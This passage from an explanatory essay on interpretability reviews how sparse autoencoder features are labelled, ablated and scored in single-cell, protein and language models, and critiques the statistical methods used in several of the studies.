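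Experts can describe some features that are missing from databases. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, argue that matching features to known pathways restricts researchers to existing knowledge. They showed an immunologist 20 randomly chosen SAE features from scGPT and 20 from another cell model, along with single neurons, without saying which were which. The immunologist could interpret more of the SAE features than of the neurons. But for nearly half of the SAE features, neither the immunologist nor an automatic pathway test found an interpretation.

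According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions for all 16,384 features in an SAE for the protein model ESMC. Lu and colleagues trained their own SAE of the same size on ESMC activations and, using a stricter test against a protein database, labelled 21.3% of its features. The share of "undescribed" features in a protein model can therefore range from zero to almost 80%, depending on what counts as a description.

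Geneformer may have an equivalent of GraphCast's grid-locked features. Most directions the SAE finds in layer 0 have no close match in later layers, but 1.8% persist through 4 to 10 layers. Only 3.7% of these persistent features have a label, compared with 59.6% of those that soon disappear. The persistent features might track something about the input format, such as a gene's position in the ranked list, which no biological database would include. Researchers could test this by moving genes to different positions and checking whether a feature follows the gene or stays at the position, as Gu and Last did by rotating the weather.

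### Tracing every feature in one layer

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the first study of how Geneformer's features affect one another, traced only the 30 features in each of four layers that had the most and strongest database matches. This choice made the results easy to interpret. For example, removing a DNA-repair feature weakened a feature in the next layer that responds to DNA damage. But this approach cannot find influential features without labels, and Kendiukhov warned that the results might not apply to them.

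The exhaustive study removed this restriction. It covered all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active on at least 0.1% of genes. For each feature, Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on 20 K562 cells with and without the feature and recorded the change in every SAE feature in layers 6, 11 and 17. The size of an effect on a later feature was

d = mean change across cells / standard deviation

An effect counted as significant if d was above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change went in the same direction in more than 70% of the cells.

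The study found 1,393,850 significant effects. The median number of effects per feature was 284 and the mean was 343, but 72 features had more than 1,000 each. The most connected feature, labelled "negative regulation of gene expression", affected 2,138 later features. Eight features affected none.

Kendiukhov describes the total as a 27-fold expansion over the 52,116 effects from "selective tracing of 30 features", but the two counts are not directly comparable. The 52,116 effects came from tracing 120 features in four layers, using ten times as many cells and including more of the later layers.

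### Eight of the top twenty

Twelve of the 20 most connected features have labels, including the top two, although Kendiukhov writes that the network's connections are "dominated by unannotated hub features". Of all 4,065 traced features, 46.2% have no label, so a random set of 20 would contain 20 × 0.462 ≈ 9.2 unlabelled features on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The top 20 contain eight, which is slightly fewer than expected and well within the range of chance.

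The result does not suggest that influential features are unusually hard to label, but the sample is too small to show that labels and influence are unrelated. If the 20 features are a random sample from a larger group, 8 out of 20 is consistent with a true share of about 22% to 61% in that group. Kendiukhov also checked the top 100 features and found no significant excess of labelled features among them.

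The 30 well-labelled features from layer 5 in the selective study had about 191 significant effects each at layer 6, while the 4,065 features in the exhaustive study averaged 171. At layer 17, the figures were 62 and 63. The best-labelled features therefore had close to average influence, although the comparison is approximate because the studies used different numbers of cells.

Selecting features by label is therefore risky, even if labels and influence are unrelated. A researcher who looked only at labelled features would have missed 8 of the top 20. The network would also have seemed to work entirely through known biology, because the selection excluded everything else.

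An experiment on attention heads, which move information between genes, shows a similar problem. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well they recovered known relationships between regulators and their target genes. Removing the top-ranked heads, which looked the most biologically meaningful, did not reduce the model's ability to predict the effects of switching genes off. Removing 20 random heads reduced it slightly, from about 0.704 to 0.697 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

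### What the number of effects measures

The tracing study counts how many later features change when a feature is removed, not how much prediction error rises. Removing a feature could change a thousand later features in ways that cancel out before the output. It could also change only one, but one that the output depends on heavily. The top 20 therefore have the most widespread effects inside the network, but might not be the features that matter most for Geneformer's predictions.

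The counting rule also favours features that are active in nearly every cell. If a feature is inactive in half the cells, removing it changes nothing there, so none of its effects can go in the same direction in more than 70% of cells. A feature vital for a rare type of cell would score zero, just as a unit vital for one class of picture hardly affected an image classifier's overall accuracy. All 20 cells came from the same line, so features that serve other tissues had little chance to show an effect.

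A high d doesn't mean that a change is large in absolute terms, because a tiny change has a high d if it is almost the same in every cell. With only 20 cells, some effects will also pass the test by chance. If a later feature's changes were normally distributed around zero, d would fall outside −0.5 to 0.5 about 4% of the time, and Kendiukhov checked nearly 14,000 later features for each ablation. The rule about direction removes some of these false effects. False effects would be extremely rare with the selective study's 200 cells, so it is somewhat reassuring that the two studies have similar averages.

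Influence in the network also differs from influence in a living cell. In the selective study, Kendiukhov used the traced effects to predict what happens to one gene when researchers suppress another, and compared the predictions with laboratory results for 282,250 pairs of genes. The predicted direction was right in 56.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The correlation between predicted and actual effect sizes was 0.038. A highly connected feature without a label is therefore weak evidence of an undiscovered biological mechanism.

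### Removing features together

Removing features one at a time can miss backups, as it can with the units of image classifiers. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three simple ways components can combine. Suppose a later feature, T, depends on two earlier features, A and B, which both have a strength of 1 on some input. The damage is the fall in T when we set A, B or both to zero.

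| How T depends on A and B | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Joint damage / sum of single damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = A + B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| T = 1 only if both are present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| T = 1 if either is present | 0 | 0 | 1 | No finite value |

When T needs both features (an AND gate), removing either one does all the damage, so removing both does less damage than the sum of the two separate removals. When either feature is enough (an OR gate), the damage appears only when both are removed. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates in language models typically link backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often connect different functions that are all needed.

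Lu and colleagues found damage that resembles the OR pattern when they removed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from their model's input. In one protein, removing two particular amino acids together lowered the model's score for "this is an enzyme" by 3.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

### Redundancy and logic gates in Geneformer

Kendiukhov removed features from Geneformer in pairs and groups of three. The main test used eight groups, each with one feature from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven of the groups, all three features had labels from the same broad area of biology. For each affected feature in layer 17, Kendiukhov computed

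R = |d(A, B and C removed)| / (|d(A removed)| + |d(B removed)| + |d(C removed)|)

The average ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three. The joint effect was larger than the sum of the single effects in only 7 of 5,000 cases.

Kendiukhov interpreted the low ratios as evidence of massive redundancy, with each feature carrying much the same information, and the near absence of ratios above 1 as a sign that Geneformer has no logic gates that need several features at once. The toy circuits are evidence against both interpretations. Redundant copies produce ratios above 1, because the damage appears only when all the copies are removed. A gate that needs several features produces ratios below 1, exactly 0.5 for two features and 0.33 for three.

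Ratios below 1 have other possible causes. If A affects T only through B, removing either one has the same effect on T as removing both. This could easily happen in groups whose members come from three successive depths of the network. An SAE feature's activation also can't fall below zero, so once one ablation has nearly switched T off, a second can't lower it much further. This limit could matter because about 80% of the effects in the selective study were decreases. Kendiukhov interpreted those decreases as a sign that features carry necessary information "rather than redundant information", which is hard to reconcile with the later conclusion that the network is massively redundant.

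There is also a simpler explanation for the ratios. Kendiukhov calculated them from d, and values of d don't add up even when the changes themselves do. Suppose removing A changes T by m on average, with a standard deviation of s across cells, and removing B does the same independently. Each feature then has a d of m/s. If the two changes simply add, removing both changes T by 2m on average, but the standard deviation grows only to √2·s. The ratio is

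(2m / √2·s) / (m/s + m/s) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The same calculation for three features gives 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. These values are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. If the standard deviation in d is that of the changes, as the selective study's description of its method suggests, the ratios are about what we would expect if the features' effects simply add up, without redundancy or logic gates. If Kendiukhov instead divided by a fixed number for each later feature, the ratios show that joint damage is less than the sum. That would fit AND gates, chains or the limit at zero, but not backup copies. Publishing the average changes before the division would settle the question.

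Using d also makes it harder to detect joint effects larger than the sum. If the joint change were 1.5 times the sum of the three single changes, with the same spread as before, R would be only about 0.87. A pure backup circuit would still stand out, because the single effects would be close to zero. Only 7 of 5,000 effects exceeded the sum, which is reasonable evidence against pure backup within these eight groups. The groups contained only labelled features, so the experiment didn't test whether unlabelled features back each other up.

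### Are the unlabelled features noise?

Some SAE features are by-products of the decomposition, as Delisle and Tan found in language models. To check whether Geneformer's unlabelled features were just noise, Kendiukhov clustered the features of each layer into 6 to 12 groups, based on which ones tend to be active together. In the four layers examined, 95% to 98.5% of the unlabelled features were in a group that also contained labelled ones.

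Kendiukhov names three limits of this evidence. Features may be active together for statistical reasons unrelated to biology. No experiment had confirmed that the groups were meaningful. And because a small number of groups covered almost every feature, an unlabelled feature would almost certainly share one with labelled features. In layer 5, for instance, 97.7% of all features were in some group, so the 95.3% for unlabelled features is unremarkable. The 104 features in that layer that belonged to no group are more interesting, because 103 of them had no label.

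Changing the features and observing the output gives stronger evidence. Kendiukhov selected 14 features from four layers whose activity rises as immune cells mature, multiplied each one's strength by five in immature cells, and measured how far Geneformer's output moved towards the gene activity typical of mature cells. The average shift, ignoring its direction, was about 0.0014 for the seven labelled features and 0.0013 for the seven unlabelled ones. In the last layer, two unlabelled features and one labelled feature moved the output towards maturity in every cell tested.

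These shifts are very small, and the experiment had no matched controls. But it measured the output directly, and in this small sample the unlabelled features had as much effect as the labelled ones.

### Unlabelled features in protein models

Protein models allow a similar test, because biologists have catalogued proteins as thoroughly as genes. Lu and colleagues replaced their model's activations in five layers with SAE reconstructions, and its score for predicting what proteins do fell only from 0.781 to 0.774. The SAE features therefore hold nearly all the information the model uses for this task, although only 13.7% of them have labels. Lu and colleagues did not ablate individual features, so they could not determine how much of that information the unlabelled ones carry.

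Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, ablated features in a small version of the protein model ESM-2. They first tried to describe each feature by the local shape of the protein where it was active, such as how sharply the chain bends. In layer 4, 61.5% of the features matched an entry in the InterPro protein database, while 92.8% had a statistically significant association with shape. Most of these associations were weak, with 81.7% scoring below 0.3 on a scale where guessing scores about 0.01 and a perfect prediction scores 1.

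One feature, number 373, had no significant match in the database and could be described only by its geometry. It was associated with the distance along the chain between amino acids that sit close together in the folded protein. Setlur and colleagues removed the feature gradually, in 11 steps, from the 20 proteins where it was most active. The model's predictions of which amino acids touch changed steadily, mainly for pairs 13 to 48 positions apart. A search limited to database labels would have missed this feature, even though its geometric description correctly indicated what removing it would affect.

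Setlur and colleagues then ablated 200 features across 947 proteins and compared each with control features that were active about as rarely. For a substantial share of the 200, ablation shifted the geometric property linked to the feature in the predicted contacts more than ablating the controls did. This is closer to a test of importance than the Geneformer tracing, because it measures the model's output and uses matched controls. But the experiment measured how the predictions changed, not whether they became less accurate, and it did not compare features with and without a database label.

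## Language models: does a well-described feature have a larger effect?

In Geneformer, a database label did little to predict how widespread a feature's effects were. Language models allow a finer comparison, because researchers can describe each feature in a sentence and score how well the sentence predicts when the feature is active. If the features with good descriptions also had the largest effects, the undescribed ones would matter less. The evidence so far is mixed. Features tied to one word affect how likely the model is to produce that word, but description scores are at best weakly related to broader measures of effect.

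### How researchers score a description

An SAE for a language model has thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually use two other language models, as Delisle and Tan did. One, the explainer, writes a short summary of what activates a feature, such as "units of measurement". The other, the judge, uses that summary to predict where the feature is active in new passages.

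*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes three versions of the judge's task. In simulation, the judge predicts the feature's strength at each token, which takes a lot of compute. In detection, it only decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it receives a passage with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those are the tokens where the feature is active. For the last two tasks, the simplest score is the share of correct answers.

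The choice of scoring task affects which features seem well described. Paulo and Belrose scored 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and found a correlation of only 0.64 between detection and fuzzing scores.

The choice of inactive passages also matters. Suppose a feature is active on the word "bank" only when it means the side of a river, but its description is just "the word bank". If the inactive passages are random, hardly any contain the word, so the judge makes almost no mistakes. But if nine in ten uses of "bank" in ordinary text refer to money, a judge using this description on ordinary text would be wrong nine times out of ten when it predicted that the feature was active.

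### What a low score can mean

A low score may reflect a poor description or a weak judge, as Delisle and Tan found when they swapped the two language models. Paulo and Belrose left out the explainer to separate the feature from its description. They looked at five short passages with highlighted tokens and tried to pick out the "intruder", the only one in which the feature was not active. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

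People were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the active passages came from the strongest tenth of the feature's activity. They scored above 80% on about a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. A person can therefore often recognise what a feature responds to without putting it into words. The language model Llama-3.1-8B scored only 27% on the task, so a researcher who used it as the judge would have concluded that most features were close to meaningless.

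A low score may also mean that the feature responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a feature is active on passages about dogs and, equally often, on passages about taxes. A description that mentions only dogs misses half of the passages that activate the feature. If the feature is active on half of the test passages, a judge using that description is right 75% of the time. The description "dogs or taxes" could score 100%, although it names two concepts.

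The feature might also be easier to describe by its effect on the output than by the text that activates it. The passages that activate it may have nothing obvious in common, even though it always makes the next word more likely to begin with M. All the scoring methods above would miss this, because they test only whether a description predicts when the feature is active.

### Description scores and steering

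The largest comparison of description scores with effects used steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They steered with 100 features from each SAE. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contained the feature's concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any rating makes the score zero.

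Wang and colleagues gave each SAE an average description score and an average steering score, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

Across all 4,005 pairs of the 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298, which means that the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The relationship was strongest (τ = 0.54) for SAEs with about 50 features active per token and slightly negative for those with 520 or more, although each of these estimates comes from only 15 SAEs.

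Many SAE features barely steer the model, which could hide a stronger relationship between description quality and steering. Wang and colleagues therefore selected the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Selection raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, and by similar factors on the other two models. The correlation between an SAE's description score and how much selection improved its steering score was −0.069, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07. Wang and colleagues concluded that among the most effective features, interpretability is at best irrelevant to steering.

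This conclusion goes further than the test supports, because Wang and colleagues measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's starting score. Suppose selection raises a well-described SAE from 0.20 to 0.50 and a poorly described one from 0.10 to 0.25. Both improve by 150%, so improvement is unrelated to description, yet the well-described SAE steers twice as well. The result shows that description scores don't predict the percentage improvement from selection. To find out whether the relationship disappears among effective features, they would need to compare description scores with the selected features' final steering scores.

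The comparison is also between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the better-described features within one SAE have larger effects. Someone deciding which features to study would need to know that.

### Features tied to a single word

Some features are active on only one word and its variants, so their descriptions are about as simple as possible. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed such features one at a time and measured the change in the logit (raw score) of each feature's word. The controls were random features from the same SAE that were not tied to a single word and whose average strength was within a factor of two of the single-word feature's.

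The main tests covered every layer for which SAEs were available, in seven combinations of a language model and a set of SAEs. Removing single-word features lowered the logit of their word more than removing the controls did in 178 of 208 layers, after a correction for testing many layers. But many of the individual effects were small, and they varied with the kind of word:

| Kind of word | Features | Average change in the word's logit | Features that changed it by more than 0.1 |
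|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Other nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% |

If the other words' logits stay the same, a drop of 0.522 in the word's logit lowers its odds by 41%, while a drop of 0.063 lowers them by 6%. A feature with a clear description can therefore have little effect even on the word it describes.

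The choice of outcome favours the single-word features. A control feature that responds to legal language, for example, would not be expected to affect the word "chair", even if it strongly affects other outputs. The experiment shows that the description correctly names an output the feature affects. To show that single-word features matter more overall, Cho and colleagues would need to compare the rise in total prediction error between the two groups.

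The way Cho and colleagues chose features could also have produced part of the result. They looked for features whose direction was similar to a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input. The Gemma models use the same embeddings to compute the output, so subtracting such a direction tends to lower that word's logit. To check this, they compared single-word features with others that were equally similar to an embedding. The single-word features still had a larger effect in eight of nine cases.

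### Features that direct attention

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, classified features without reading any text. They multiplied each feature's direction by the model's output weights to see which tokens it promotes. They called a feature semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and it favoured a few tokens strongly over the rest. Removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control features. Like Cho and colleagues, they measured the effect on the feature's own token.

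Liu and Deng then looked for a function not tied to particular words. An attention head compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from the tokens before it, and copies information from those that match best. A feature can therefore change its token's query, which affects which earlier tokens match it, or change its token's key, which can make later tokens more likely to match it. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to predict which features strongly affect queries or keys in the next layer, then removed those features. For features that change the query, the median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of the controls, depending on the model and layer. For features that change the key, it was 9 to 37 times that of the controls.

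Each control had a direction of the same length as its feature's and was active at the same token. But Liu and Deng tested each feature on the passage where it was most active, while its control may have been only weakly active there. This could exaggerate the ratios, although it is unlikely to explain the largest ones.

In most layers of both Gemma models, features without a clear token meaning had stronger potential interactions with attention than features with one, based on the weights alone. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, features that recognise particular input words had stronger interactions than other features. The ranking of described and undescribed features can depend on whether researchers measure the effect on words or on attention. Neither measure shows how much the model's prediction error would rise if a feature were removed.

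### Effects on a different word each time

Measuring the effect on one fixed word also misses features that help with a different word in every prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues call such features "pointer-like" in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026). In one of their tasks, a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model must repeat the word that followed it the first time. A feature that helps with this should raise the logit of whichever word is correct.

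Suppose there are 100 possible answers, each correct in 1% of prompts, and the feature raises the correct answer's logit by 2. Averaged over all prompts, each word's logit rises by only 0.02, so the feature would seem unimportant for every word even though it helps with every prompt. An effect profile should therefore include the effect on the correct answer to each prompt as well as on fixed words.

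Hoang and colleagues removed features from three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the logits changed across many prompts. Few features changed the logits in the same way each time. For pointer-like features, the changes mostly had no simple pattern. Features associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had structured effects, but these usually varied in several ways. A feature can therefore have a clear description and affect the output without pushing it in one consistent direction.

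### Predicting effects from activity or from slopes

A description score depends only on the text and on when the feature is active. Guo and colleagues proved that activations and outputs on natural inputs usually don't determine the result of an intervention, so description scores usually don't determine it either. Two networks could behave identically on all the text used for scoring, and so have identical description scores, but respond differently when researchers remove the feature.

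With access to the network's weights, researchers can calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation. These sensitivities form the gradient, written ∇F, where F is the log-probability of the answer. For a feature with strength f and direction d at a single token, the predicted effect of ablation is

predicted change in F = −f × (d · ∇F)

The product d · ∇F gives the slope of the output along the feature's direction. If the feature is active at several tokens, its total predicted effect is the sum of the predictions for each token. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, gives the slopes for all features at once.

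Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models, using factual questions, word puzzles and arithmetic. Among ablations that had any effect, the slope correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases. The regression on activations was correct in 17–35% of cases. It did worse than chance partly because it used only the final token of the prompt. For a feature active only at earlier tokens, it predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

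The slope was also better for choosing features. It identified the feature with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, versus three for a ranking based on activity and one for the regression coefficient. The slope works best for small changes. When Guo and colleagues added features at five times their highest observed strength, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half.

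In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in features related to truth. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, could predict which answer the model would give. Of the 100 SAE features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

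On questions not used to rank the features, removing 28 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 12.2% of the answers. Removing 28 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%, and removing random sets of 28 changed 1.0%. The random sets were not matched for activity, and most SAE features are inactive on any given input, so removing a random set may often change nothing. The probe-only features are a better comparison because they were clearly active. In the main experiment, removing them shifted the probe's reading much more than removing the shared features did, but had less effect on the answers.

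### Features active on a large share of tokens

Most SAE features are active on only a few tokens, but some are active on 10–50% of tokens. Researchers call these dense latents ("latent" is another word for an SAE feature). They are hard to describe from the text that activates them because there is so much of it. Some researchers have suspected that they are artefacts of training the SAE, and one team has proposed a penalty to get rid of them.

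Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this suspicion by retraining. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and found all its dense features, those active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed these features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. If the training procedure alone produced dense features, the new SAE should have learned some, but it learned almost none. As a control, they removed the directions of the same number of non-dense features instead, and an SAE trained on those activations still learned dense features. They found the same with an SAE twice as large.

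The experiment shows that dense features come from particular directions in the model's activations, but not that the model uses those directions or that each dense feature is a separate variable. The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied was also a real property of the activations, but the SAE had split it arbitrarily among several features. Sun and colleagues likewise warn that dense features may cover the right directions without matching the model's own variables.

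Many dense features form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, probably because an SAE feature cannot have a negative strength. To represent a variable v that can be positive or negative along a direction d, the SAE needs two features:

f₁ = max(v, 0) and f₂ = max(−v, 0), so that f₁d + f₂(−d) = vd

If v is positive half the time, each feature is active on half of the tokens. Ablating one feature removes only the positive or only the negative values of v, so ablating features one at a time will measure only part of v's effect.

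### What some dense features do

Sun and colleagues found simple descriptions for several groups of dense features. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others, in early layers, distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in". In layer 25, about a fifth of the dense features promote or suppress words that begin with a particular letter. These features are much easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

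Another group affects how evenly the model spreads probability across words. These features lie mostly along directions that the output weights almost ignore, so they have little direct effect on any word. But the model rescales its activation to a fixed length before computing the output. Suppose the activation has a part of size 3 that favours one word over another and a perpendicular part of size 4 that the output ignores. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the useful part is 3/5 = 0.6. Without the ignored part it would be 3/3 = 1. If the difference between the two words' logits is five times the useful part, removing the ignored part raises the difference from 3 to 5 and the probability of the favoured word from 95.3% to 99.3%.

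Removing one pair of these features made the model's predictions more confident. One of the two had a much larger effect on confidence than any other feature tested, including 50 random controls. When Sun and colleagues repeated the ablation with the scaling factor held at its original value, the effect shrank substantially, as expected from the example. No clear description fits the tokens that activate these features, but their effect can be described as "lowers the model's confidence". Other features of the same kind had hardly any effect on confidence.

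Another group of features, in the middle layers, seems to change meaning from one text to another. In one text, one feature of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features were active on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues amplified one feature or the other while the model continued a text, and had a language model judge which feature's topic the continuation matched. The judge could not decide in 4.3% of cases when it was given examples from the same text, and in 71.1% when the examples came from other texts. Such a feature might be described as "the topic this text is currently about", but not by a fixed list of topics.

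Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense features. Some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of several ordinary features, and others may have functions nobody has thought to test. For most of the groups they described, they did not measure how much removing the features raises the prediction error. The evidence therefore supports "features, not bugs" well for the directions as a whole, but less well for each individual feature.

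### When other parts of the model compensate

Researchers call it self-repair when later layers compensate for an ablated part. Suppose a feature raises the logit of the correct answer by 1, and a later attention head adds 0.7 only when the feature is missing. Removing the feature alone lowers the logit by 0.3. Removing both lowers it by 1, because the head was contributing nothing while the feature was present.

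The rescaling described above can compensate for a removed feature even without a backup component. Suppose a feature contributes 3 and the rest of the activation contributes 4 in a perpendicular direction, and both support the correct answer equally per unit of length. Their combined support after rescaling is (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4. If the scale stayed the same, removing the feature would leave 4/5 = 0.8. But the activation is now shorter, so the model divides by 4 instead of 5, leaving 4/4 = 1. The measured loss is therefore 0.4 instead of 0.6, which means rescaling offsets a third of the feature's direct effect.

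Researchers can check whether compensation explains a small ablation effect by removing the feature while holding later components at their original values, as Sun and colleagues did with the scaling factor. If the effect grows when a component is held fixed, that component had been compensating. In their experiment the effect shrank, which means the feature affected confidence through the rescaling.

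To measure what they call recovery, Cho and colleagues removed a single-word feature, applied the model's output weights directly to the activation at the same layer, and checked whether the word's rank stayed within about twice its original value. It did for 96–98% of features in LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, and for 62–71% in the corresponding collection for the two Gemma-2 models. They interpreted high recovery as a sign that other features compensate.

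This shows that other parts of the activation already supported the word, or that the feature contributed little. It is not evidence of self-repair, because no later layer could have responded by that point. The difference between the two collections is also hard to interpret because they come from different language models.

Cho and colleagues' results for different depths are compatible with self-repair. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a single-word feature from the first quarter of the layers lowered its word's final logit by an average of 0.020, compared with 0.262 in the last quarter. Yet the early removals caused about seven times as much total disruption in later layers. Much of this difference in disruption may reflect the number of layers that follow, since the model has 26 layers, and a layer in the first quarter has about 22 after it, while one in the last quarter has about three. Compensation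 by later layers could still explain the small effect on the final output, but Cho and colleagues did not hold those layers fixed to find out.

### Good descriptions of random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its features should not matter for prediction. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether such features can still receive good descriptions. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features, and they scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

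In the largest model, the average description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise every time the word appeared. Description scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring method does not give every feature a high score.

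One likely reason for the high scores is that a random network preserves much of the information in its input. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few word-related patterns, written x = Dz, where the columns of D are the patterns and z holds their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the patterns but not their strengths, so each pattern is still active on the same words. An SAE can recover the new patterns, and a description such as "active on the word chair" will be accurate. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but these largely preserved the structure in small experiments by Heap and colleagues.

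The features of random networks tended to be simpler than those of trained ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while in random models the activity stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. The average description score did not reflect this difference. A high score may therefore show only that a feature repeats information from the input, which is especially easy for single-word features.

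The problem extends beyond descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. The paper argues that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives.

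The choice of outcome also matters for ablation. Removing a feature from a random network still changes its logits, and removing one tied to a single word may well change them more than removing a matched control does. But the network's prediction error is already very high, so removing a feature does little to raise it. Measuring changes in the output could therefore make features look important in a network that can't predict text, while measuring error against the true next word would not.

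## Language models: the part of the activations that no feature captures

An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of features plus a reconstruction error, e. Even a perfect description of every feature would leave e undescribed, because e is whatever the features fail to reproduce. Researchers can still ablate e, and doing so makes language models noticeably worse at predicting text. This matters for safety because a search through the features for a dangerous property does not cover e.

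### Running a model on the reconstruction

To ablate e, researchers replace the activation h at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, h − e, and let the later layers run as usual. They usually convert the resulting rise in the model's cross-entropy loss to a score:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the unchanged model, L_SAE is its loss when it runs on the reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the whole activation. A score of 1 means that removing e does not increase the loss.

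Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.3 when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and 12.0 when zeros replace them. The score is (12.0 − 3.3)/(12.0 − 3.0) = 96.7%, but the remaining 0.3 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) is a substantial drop in quality. It raises the perplexity from exp(3.0) ≈ 20.1 to exp(3.3) ≈ 27.1, an increase of 35%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and equals the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain.

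The score is high because replacing a whole layer's activations with zeros raises the loss so much. A model that gave the same probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln(50,000) ≈ 10.8, so the model with zeros in this example does worse than uniform guessing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that some studies use the average activation instead of zeros, so their scores can't be compared with the others. If using the average gave a loss of 7.0, the same SAE would score 3.7/4.0 = 92.5%.

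The score also depends on how many features the SAE may use at once. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found that the score approached 1 for both types of SAE they trained when enough features were active. A score near 1 is therefore impressive only if few features were active.

Comparing the damaged model with a weaker one gives a better sense of scale. The Pythia language models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters differ by roughly 0.3 nats. Both learned from the same amount of text, so training the smaller one took about a seventh of the computing power. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison for GPT-4 and an SAE with 16 million features. When GPT-4 ran on the SAE's reconstruction, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing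 power.

Replacing activations at many layers does more damage, because each layer then works from inputs that are already wrong. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced every multilayer-perceptron block in an 18-layer model with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but have features that predict a block's output from its input. The transcoders had 10 million features in total. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the test excluded those on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

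### A random error of the same size

Like any ablation effect, the damage from removing e needs a matched control. In 2024 Wes Gurnee ran one on GPT-2. For each token, Gurnee replaced the activation either with the SAE's reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. The measure of damage was the KL divergence between the original prediction P and the altered prediction Q:

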